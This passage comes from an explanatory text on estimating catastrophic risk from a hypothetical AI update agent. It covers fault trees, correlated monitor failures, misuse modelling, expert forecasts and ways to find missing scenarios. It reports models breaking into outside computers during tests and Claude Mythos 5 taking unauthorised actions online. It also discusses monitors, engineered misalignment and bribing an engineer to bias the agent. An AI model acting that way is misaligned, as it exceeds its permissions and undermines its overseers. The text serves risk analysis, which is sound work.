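- The loss then exceeds the threshold in the scope statement in one case in four (0.25).

Multiplying them gives the yearly rate of catastrophe:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005

That is once in 2,000 years. Each fraction applies only to cases that have reached its stage, so the monitor's 0.1 must be its failure rate on faults the checker missed, which may differ from its failure rate on faults in general.

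The evidence for the four figures varies in quality. The company can take the rate of faulty updates from its own logs and manufacturers' recall notices, and it can measure how well the checker catches faults by planting some in practice updates. The last figure is the hardest to support, because no hospital has yet been through such a night and the outcome depends on how many spare pumps the wards have and how quickly nurses notice a failure.

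The last figure also leaves out how far a loss would exceed the threshold. Suppose that of every 100 rollback failures, 20 kill or seriously injure 51 to 500 people and 5 kill or seriously injure more than 500. The yearly rate of the larger disaster is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0001. Assessors can repeat this calculation for several sizes of loss to draw the risk curve.

### When the monitor shares the checker's weakness

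Now suppose the rollback monitor runs on the same underlying model as the checker. It will often overlook the same faults, so its chance of failing once the checker has failed rises from 0.1 to 0.5:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0025

The catastrophe now happens once in 400 years, five times as often as before. A disaster that harms more than 500 people is now as likely as one that harms more than 50 used to be.

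Ordinary tests could easily fail to show that two safety barriers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a company tests a checker and a monitor on the same 1,000 dangerous faults, and each misses 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 faults get past both barriers. If the barriers share a blind spot, 50 might. Each barrier's success rate is 90% in either case, so to tell the cases apart, the company has to look at how the monitor performs on the 100 faults that the checker missed.

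### Comparing the total with a tolerance

The assessors add two more pathways. In the direct one, the agent makes an unrequested repair that silences bedside alarms, at a rate of 0.0002 a year. In the facilitated one, criminals steal an administrator's login, at a rate of 0.001 a year. Assessors can add rates this small, provided no scenario appears under two headings, because the chance of two such disasters in one year is a few in a million. The total is 0.0017 a year if the monitor has its own model and 0.0037 if it uses the same model as the checker.

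The company has decided to tolerate a total of at most 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one in 1,000 years. Neither design meets this limit. The risk from the stolen login alone reaches the limit, so no improvement to the checker or the monitor could be enough.

The company considers three changes. It could give the monitor a separate model. It could install updates in stages, which would cut from 0.25 to 0.05 the chance that an uncorrected fault causes losses above the threshold. Or it could require customers to approve the agent's work through a separate account, which would cut the rate for the stolen login from 0.001 to 0.0002.

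| Changes | Faulty mass update | Silenced alarms | Stolen login | Total | Within 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | No |
| Separate model | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | No |
| Staged rollout | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | No |
| Customer approval | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | No |
| Separate model and staged rollout | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | No |
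| Separate model and customer approval | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Staged rollout and customer approval | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| All three | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Yes |

No single change brings the total within the tolerance, and every combination that does includes customer approval. A staged rollout would also limit the harm from silenced alarms, an effect the table leaves out. But even if it removed that pathway entirely, the total without customer approval would be 0.0011, still above the tolerance. The two pairs that meet the tolerance do so narrowly, which leaves almost no room for pathways that nobody has thought of.

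### SaferAI's method for estimating misuse

The company can test the checker by planting faults and counting failures, but it can't count how many criminals will try to steal a login or measure how much the agent would help them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's six-step method for such cases.

Assessors first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. This gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and assessors keep a small set that are plausible and mostly have precedents.

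They then divide each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several stages, as in the faulty update example. For cyberattacks, the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers.

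Separating the factors reveals changes that a single estimate might hide. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly damage is $5 million. If AI raises these figures to 150 groups, eight attempts each, 4% and $600,000, the damage rises almost sixfold to $28.8 million, even though no factor has more than doubled.

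The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. Murray and colleagues rely on historical rates, incident reports and review by specialists. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

Next, assessors choose indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because running them on every new model takes few resources. Trials that compare how people perform with and without AI give more direct evidence, but their results go out of date quickly.

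The fifth step links these scores to the factors. Experts suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to get through a particular stage of an attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. Assessors repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to obtain a curve, from which they can read a new estimate whenever a more capable model appears.

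This link is the most ambitious and the weakest part of the method. A hacking puzzle has a known solution and no active defenders, so experts have to infer a great deal about real attacks from it. Nobody has data that directly shows whether their inferences are right.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how widely the overall estimate could vary.

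Multiplying best guesses can understate the average risk, an error that simulation can also correct. Suppose the four original figures for the faulty update are middle estimates, each with a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, about 90% of results lie between 0.00006 and 0.0045. The middle result is still 0.0005, but the average is about 0.0012, because the high results are further from the middle than the low ones. This pathway's average alone would then exceed the company's whole tolerance of 0.001. Multiplying gives the right average only if the figures are themselves averages, as the table above assumes.

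Murray and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the method. Like Anthropic's estimate for new kinds of weapons, it leaves out the likelihood that better odds of success attract more attackers. It also captures uncertainty about the average loss better than it captures rare, extreme losses, which it probably underestimates. That is a serious limitation for assessing catastrophes, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, so many systemic pathways need other methods.

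### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to states conducting espionage. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each scenario, they compared the baseline with the best AI of autumn 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve them all.

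The AI of 2025 raised the expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for deceptive emails sent by amateurs, because AI could already personalise messages and research targets. The hypothetical AI raised the expected damage further, and it is probably the better guide to late 2026, when the strongest models can break into a well-defended test network without human help.

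AI raised the risk mainly by adding attackers in some of the nine scenarios, and by improving their chance of success or increasing the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The estimates for sabotage of large infrastructure were based on the assumption that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated attacks but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. A power company that uses the update agent should therefore expect the risk to rise in jumps as AI overcomes particular obstacles.

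Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. AI tools may mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The drop may instead come from a flaw in the estimates, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the attack has not changed.

Murray and colleagues produced most of their estimates by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts, because each scenario needs dozens of estimates and few people know both AI and cybersecurity. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As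 a result, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted.

The human figures may still be wrong. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert didn't take the baseline into account, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards, both of which could overstate the damage.

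### Bands and words instead of numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors should use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities for events with little or no history. According to Murray and colleagues, this scheme combines likelihood bands with severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a matrix with ten levels of risk. To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. This formula suits the case of the stolen login but not the case of the pumps, where the agent installs a faulty update and nobody misuses anything.

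Bands are a more honest way to present a rough estimate, but they can hide differences that matter. With tenfold bands, the faulty update's rate of 0.0005 falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With a shared model, its rate rises to 0.0025 and falls in the next band up, so the weakness shows. But the totals of 0.0017 and 0.0037 fall in the same band, although the second is more than double the first, while figures as close as 0.0009 and 0.0011 fall in different bands. Bands also become useless if assessors apply them too early. Multiplying four factors known only by their tenfold bands gives a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom. Assessors should multiply their best figures before putting the result into a band.

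Verbal ratings such as Anthropic's "low" are vaguer still. A manager at the update agent's company could call totals of 0.0009, 0.0017 and 0.0037 all "low", although only 0.0009 meets the tolerance. Murray and colleagues add that vaguely worded predictions are hard to prove wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage could fit almost any outcome, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly losses barely change, the assessors know they have to revise the model.

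Words like "low" can still usefully summarize different kinds of evidence, such as alignment tests and staff interviews, that nobody knows how to convert into one figure. A company could make these words much more informative by publishing the range of probabilities each one covers. If "low" meant that the chance of exceeding a stated loss was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, outsiders could at least say whether they agreed with the rating.

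### What expert panels predict

Researchers have also asked large panels how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe anywhere in the world, with results that seem to conflict.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports the full results of the MIT study of 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments take no extra precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With "pragmatic" precautions, both figures fell to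 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a different panel in May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that these experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute also publishes forecasts by four leading AI models, with medians of 0.47% for 2030 and 6% for 2050. It cites a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

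The table compares the panels' questions as well as their answers. The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | What counts | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the MIT study | For each risk, the worst level of any of ten kinds of harm, such as over 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion | At least 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks |
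| The institute's experts | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050 |
| The institute's experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Four AI models | A global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050 |

### How far definitions explain the gap

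For the institute's main question, a catastrophe has to kill roughly 800 million people. In the MIT study, one million deaths can be enough, and some outcomes can count as catastrophic without any deaths. The study's full scale of harm, which MIT FutureTech published, lists a global loss of privacy and authoritarian lock-in among the catastrophic outcomes. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe. News coverage can focus on deaths instead of this wider definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although it gives the wider definition further down.

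The institute's own panel provides the best evidence that definitions matter. When the threshold fell from a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion, the experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2050 rose from 2% to 62%. They also gave a 25% chance that an event meeting the lower threshold, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 15% by 2031, about fifty times their forecast for the larger catastrophe by 2030.

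That brings the panels' estimates much closer but doesn't fully reconcile them. The rough 15% covers every kind of AI-driven event, including any that would meet the MIT study's thresholds for deaths or financial loss, yet the MIT experts gave 21.5% to a single category of risk. Intangible harms such as lost privacy might explain the remaining difference.

The MIT experts may also have counted losses that accumulate, since they considered how much harm a risk would do over five years rather than in a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. Not all of this crime involves AI, but an expert who expected AI to play a part in most of it could conclude that losses would reach the financial threshold without any single disaster.

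The estimates also depend on how researchers summarise the answers. Saeri and colleagues report averages, whereas the institute reports medians (the middle answers). If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9% but the median is 1%. The MIT experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, so averaging may have raised their figures considerably.

Some of the gap may reflect real differences of opinion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. But on the institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, superforecasters gave the higher probability, 70% against the experts' 62%. Beliefs about AI progress also matter, since the institute's experts put the larger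 catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly.

Combining the 18 risks from the MIT study into one total would be misleading because the same event could count under several of them. A cyberattack on power grids, for example, could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and under competition between developers. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

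These forecasts can help set priorities. The institute's forecasters most often expected an AI-driven harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and the update agent's deployment could lead to either. The forecasts cannot replace estimates specific to the update agent, because they do not cover its checker or its customers.

### Can anyone rely on these numbers?

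The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually base a probability on the record of similar past events or on a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. They have neither for human extinction by AI, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's view the numbers are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. A good record of forecasting elections or prices doesn't show that someone can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

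Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 3%. If 2030 passes safely, the first gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 97%. The result favours the first by a ratio of only 1.03, which is almost no evidence. The company has the same problem with its totals, because a year without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely whether the true rate was 0.0017 or 0.0037.

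However, it can test some of the stages. If it plants 200 faults and the checker misses 20, the true miss rate is probably between 6% and 15%. Tests like this reduce how much of the total rests on judgement alone, but they don't make it reliable, because the chance of exceeding the loss threshold is still largely a judgement. The objection is therefore stronger against a single figure for human extinction than against an estimate for a chain of events in one product.

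Comparisons can also remain sound when totals are wrong, if the error changes both sides by the same factor. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their cyber models for decisions but recommend comparisons to help set priorities. If the update agent submits two dangerous updates a year instead of 0.2, the rates with a shared and a separate model both rise tenfold, and the rate with the separate model is still a fifth of the rate with the shared one.

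Errors are less likely to cancel between pathways that rest on different evidence. With a shared model, the faulty update has a rate of 0.0025 and the stolen login 0.001, so a threefold error in either figure could reverse their order. The silenced alarms, at 0.0002, would still rank below the faulty update even if one figure were three times too high and the other three times too low. Assessors should check each ranking this way before using it to divide a budget.

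SaferAI's rankings have not yet had a demanding test of this kind. The human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, so nobody knows whether they would rank all nine in the same order as the simulated experts did. If the two groups disagreed about the order as much as they did about the amount of damage, even the comparisons between scenarios would be doubtful.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. For the update agent, a staged rollout is one such policy, since it also limits the damage from ordinary faults that break equipment without hurting anyone. The case for customer approval depends more on the numbers. Under the table's estimates, the company needs that approval to meet the tolerance, but if the true rate for the stolen login were 0.0006 instead of 0.001, a separate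 model and a staged rollout would be enough.

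## Testing the list for missing pathways

The update agent's totals include only the pathways that its assessors thought of, and people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed volunteers a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a last branch for all other problems. The volunteers estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. Another group received a tree without the starting system, ignition system and vandalism branches.

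People who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under those three branches and 8% under "all other problems". The group with the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", where the missing failures belonged, but they put only 14% there. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

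Some volunteers may have counted an ignition fault as a battery fault rather than forgotten it, but either mistake would lead a manager to spend too much on batteries. Adding an "other risks" line to a risk assessment doesn't solve the problem, because the shortened tree had one and people gave it too little weight.

### Detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Besides giving missing scenarios too little weight, people can give vivid ones too much. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report an experiment they ran in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The combination can't be more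 likely than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. An invasion gives people a reason to expect the suspension, so the longer story is easier to believe.

Warning people about such errors may not help much. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people misjudge how common different causes of death are, partly because some are easier to remember or imagine. People could not correct for this when told to.

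The way assessors divide a list also affects how important each pathway seems. According to *Fault Trees*, people considered a branch more important when they saw it as two branches, although extra detail alone had only small effects. The pump scenario has a fault tree and an event tree, while the slow loss of technicians has a few sentences, so a reader could easily overrate the pump scenario. Assessors can reduce this error by estimating the probability of each broad pathway before they write any scenarios for it. If they later give a single scenario a higher probability than its whole pathway, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

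### Why nobody can prove a list complete

A computer that finds every minimal cut set in a fault tree still cannot determine whether the tree includes every event that could happen in a hospital. In 1978, a committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and considered it impossible for such an analysis to be mathematically complete. The committee said analysts could only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they had left out contributed little to the risk.

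That is harder to show for AI, partly because language models can fail in ways that hide errors in their output, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

Studies in health care suggest that even a careful team can miss many possible failures. *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) compared two teams of health professionals who examined how hospitals use two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at one clinic on the same day. One workshop produced 61 risks and the other 72, and each found fewer than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the problems that earlier investigations and staff interviews had revealed.

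These lists included minor problems, and teams may agree more about the most serious dangers. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt any list made by one team using one method.

### Anthropic's argument that its list is sufficient

The August 2026 risk report from Anthropic addresses this problem directly. It divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight listed pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

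The first two parts concern misalignment that emerges without anyone intending it. A person or an AI system introduces "engineered" misalignment on purpose, for example by planting training data. Nearly all the detailed analysis concerns the eight pathways, so the overall rating also depends on the other two parts being small. Anthropic defends this assumption in its last two claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient" and "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low".

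The argument about unlisted pathways is essentially that staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight. Critics find this unsatisfying because it treats a failure to think of more pathways as evidence that there are few left to find. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that an important pathway is missing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a pathway, finding nothing lowers the assessor's estimate to about 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the estimate falls only to about 44%.

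*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on the pilot report, with information from hundreds of people. That work produced nine "representative" pathways, which suggests a sample rather than a full list. Anthropic later dropped one, leaks that sabotage the developer, and had added none by August 2026. In the meantime, models had broken into outside organisations' computers to complete tests, which none of the pathways describes. The lack of additions could mean that the first list was very good, but given these break-ins, it probably also means that the company was not looking hard for more.

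Mowshowitz rejects the sufficiency claim by comparing the pathways to a "held out test set". Developers test an AI model on examples they kept out of its training, because a good score on examples it has already seen proves little. Similarly, if a company designed its safeguards with eight dangers in mind, showing that they handle those eight is weak evidence that they would handle an unexpected one. Anthropic's internal monitors have instructions to look for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways, and for broader signs of trouble, such as deception and attempts to avoid observation, which should catch some unlisted dangers. Mowshowitz suggests adding a category for anything the monitor doesn't understand, which would help with the rest.

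According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also relies on the sufficiency claim to narrow the irreversible dangers from internal use to two pathways, self-copying and a long-running unmonitored deployment. If the list is incomplete, the case for narrowing them is weaker too.

Anthropic considers engineered misalignment unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it would be hard to hide from monitoring and few people would want the result. Mowshowitz replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. For example, a pump manufacturer might bribe an engineer to train the update agent to favour its products, and the agent might later approve a faulty update that it would otherwise have rejected.

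### What outside reviewers found missing

Outside reviewers did not question the list at first. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they agreed that low risk across the nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall. Their main disagreement was about whether a model could reason its way to harmful actions without visible signs.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in important fields. METR objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, which could also contribute to the danger. It also criticised the staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence, which had a small sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low,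 but only because later evidence supported that conclusion.

The omitted possibility was happening within months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers still controlled the process. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. But an Anthropic co-founder noted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) that AI could not make the most important contributions to training on its own.

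Faster research leaves less time to check each new model, though it is not itself a catastrophe. Anthropic overlooked this acceleration in its February argument because it treated full automation as the event to watch for. The update agent's list could contain the same mistake. If its slow scenario begins when hospitals have no technicians left who can install software by hand, assessors may overlook the years when half of them have left and the rest could not cope with an emergency.

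A pathway can also appear in a report without affecting its conclusion. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses the danger that misaligned behaviour spreads between copies of a model while they are in use. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model did not mention this. Anthropic's Mythos report did, and the review considered the analysis largely good, but none of the later sections on overall risk referred to it. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that Anthropic's August report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks.

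### Start again with another team

The best way to test a list is to have a second team write its own. The company gives this team the scope statement, the agent's access settings and time with staff at hospitals and power companies, but not the first team's list. Someone else then compares the lists, counting two scenarios as the same if they follow the same causal route and the same barriers would stop them.

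Suppose the first team lists 30 scenarios, the new team lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The new team found 12 of the first team's 30 scenarios, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all scenarios, its own 24 must be 40% of the total, which is therefore about 60:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of items they share. The teams have found 42 different scenarios between them, so about 18 remain that neither has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many fish in the next catch have marks. The same formula applied to the two antibiotic lists gives about 147 possible failures, of which the teams had found 83.

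The estimate is very rough because the lists are so short. For the update agent, a 95% range would be about 7 to 42 unseen scenarios, even if the teams were independent and every scenario was equally easy to find.

In practice, neither condition holds, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of thinking of each obvious one but only a 10% chance for each obscure one. On average, each team lists 45, and about 32 or 33 of those appear on both lists, mostly because the same scenarios are obvious to both teams. The formula then gives a total of about 62, with only five unseen, when more than 40 are missing.

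Software engineers have checked such estimates against documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that with too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could substantially underestimate the number of remaining defects. The estimate can also be too high if the person comparing the lists does not notice that two descriptions refer to the same scenario.

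The new team should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. If software engineers wrote the first list in a workshop, the company could ask nurses and grid operators to write the next one using STPA. If both teams use AI, they should use different models. The August report from Anthropic includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors of reasoning but probably shares some assumptions with the people who trained it. Reviewers who see only the company's own account are limited in a similar way, because it directs their attention to the pathways already in it. Jurkovic and colleagues had this limitation when they reviewed the August report.

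Assessors can turn the car experiment into a test of how well a reviewer finds gaps. They delete five known scenarios from a copy of the list and ask the reviewer what is missing. A reviewer who restores only one of the five has provided little evidence that the original list is complete.

### Match recent incidents to the list

Someone who did not write the list should next collect recent incidents and look for a scenario that covers each one. The incidents should include ordinary software failures as well as AI accidents, and preferably some that happened after the team finished the list. A scenario should count as a match only if it describes the kind of event that started the incident and at least one of the barriers that failed, because a vague scenario such as "the agent behaves unexpectedly" would match almost anything.

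This rule can reveal differences between incidents that look alike. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models reached the internet because an outside partner had misconfigured a test. Anthropic also describes a case the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A scenario that begins with a misconfigured test covers the July cases but not the August one. Assessors who had only that scenario might check network settings more carefully, which would not have prevented the August incident.

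Suppose 3 of 20 incidents match nothing on the update agent's list. Each of the three suggests a scenario to add, but the 15% figure is of little use because the true share of unmatched incidents could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even if all 20 matched, the comparison would mainly test the early steps of the scenarios, since most incidents end long before a catastrophe.

### Remove each barrier in turn

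The assessors then take each barrier in turn and imagine that it has stopped working without anyone noticing, as happened to Anthropic's biological filters. They ask what could now go wrong that the barrier would have prevented, and check whether the list includes it.

Removing the checker will probably add few new scenarios, because most of the update agent's scenarios already include the checker's failure. Removing less prominent barriers reveals more. For example, devices accept an update only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. This check can fail by blocking a good update as well as by admitting a bad one. If the certificate behind the signature expires, every device of that make may reject an urgent repair on the same night, while criminals are already exploiting the flaw it fixes.

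Some barriers are checks that people carry out but nobody has written down. A technician at one power company may read the agent's schedule every evening and report anything odd by phone. If that technician retires, the check disappears without any setting changing or alarm sounding. Assessors can find such checks by asking staff about the last time they caught a problem and how they noticed it.

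With 12 barriers, the assessors have 12 single removals and 66 pairs to consider. They can start with pairs that share a component, such as the login service or the underlying model.

Outsiders can also look for weaknesses within a barrier. Mowshowitz reports that a METR staff member who tested Anthropic's monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. This is moderately reassuring about the severity of the unknown weaknesses, but it shows that the company's list was incomplete.

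### Look for places that are suspiciously empty

Finally, the assessors sort the scenarios by kind and by where the harm begins. The table shows the result for some of the update agent's scenarios.

| Kind | Begins at hospitals | Begins at power companies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hidden pump fault; silenced alarms; updates during a freeze | Failed restart while hospital generators are off |
| Facilitated | Planted instructions; corrupted pump update | Stolen login; attack by a hospital technician |
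| Systemic | Loss of technicians who can install updates | Several vendors' restarts on one cold evening |

No cell is empty, but the one for direct scenarios that begin at a power company looks weak, because its only scenario also needs a badly timed job at the hospitals. Yet the agent has command rights at 60 power companies and can make mistakes there too. For example, it could install a faulty update on the equipment that disconnects overloaded power lines. The fault would have no effect until the first heatwave, when rising demand would cause the equipment to disconnect healthy lines and the region would lose power. This is the pump scenario in a different industry, and the assessors may have missed it because harm to patients is easier to imagine than a fault on a power line.

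An empty cell can be correct. If the agent could only read data at power companies, there might be no plausible direct scenario in that cell. The assessors should write down the reason so that someone can check it when the agent's access rights change.

### Signs of a poor list and a rule for stopping

A list is suspect if every scenario ends with a safeguard working, or if it contains only dangers the company had dealt with before the assessment began. It is also suspect if all the scenarios resemble the last accident in the news, or if the list has stayed the same while the product gained customers and access rights. A large overlap between two teams' lists is a poor sign if the teams came from the same office.

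A reasonable rule is to have people who have not seen the list lead each round of the four tests, and to stop when two consecutive rounds add no scenario that could both exceed the loss threshold and get past the existing barriers.

Before stopping, the company should also leave room in its tolerance for unlisted risk. If 18 scenarios remain unseen besides the 42 on the lists, and they are as dangerous on average, they would add about 43% to the total risk. The risk for the design with a separate model and customer approval would rise from 0.0009 catastrophes a year to about 0.0013, above the tolerance of 0.001. The risk for the design with all three changes would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0007, still within the tolerance. The unseen scenarios may be less likely than the listed ones, which would explain why nobody thought of them, but they may also be more dangerous because nobody has built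 a barrier against them.

If a third round still produces serious new scenarios, the company should probably reduce what the agent can do instead of listing more scenarios. For instance, it could let the agent reach only a few sites a night. Limits like this can also contain failures that nobody has described.

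## Using the list in company decisions and law

A list of scenarios reduces risk only if it changes someone's decisions. For each serious scenario, the company therefore needs to write down which test results would indicate too much danger, what it will do in response, and who has the authority to do it. It should write these rules before it has any results, because afterwards everyone will know which rules would delay the product.

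### From one scenario to a decision

Suppose the update agent's company wants to move the agent to a more capable model. The stolen login is the scenario that this change affects most, since a better model could do more of the criminals' work for them. The company's rule might look like this:

| Step | Entry for the stolen login |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals steal an administrator's login and use the agent to cut off a power company's supply |
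| Capability threshold | More than 1 in 10 people who know computers but not power systems can cause an outage at a practice power company within two days |
| Test | With the same stolen login, 20 such people use the agent and 20 use update software that contains no AI |
| Required safeguard | Customers approve every job through a separate account |
| Release or delay | No customer receives the new model until its approval account works |
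| Triggers for reassessment | A new model or new access rights; a stolen login at any vendor; a job that runs without approval |

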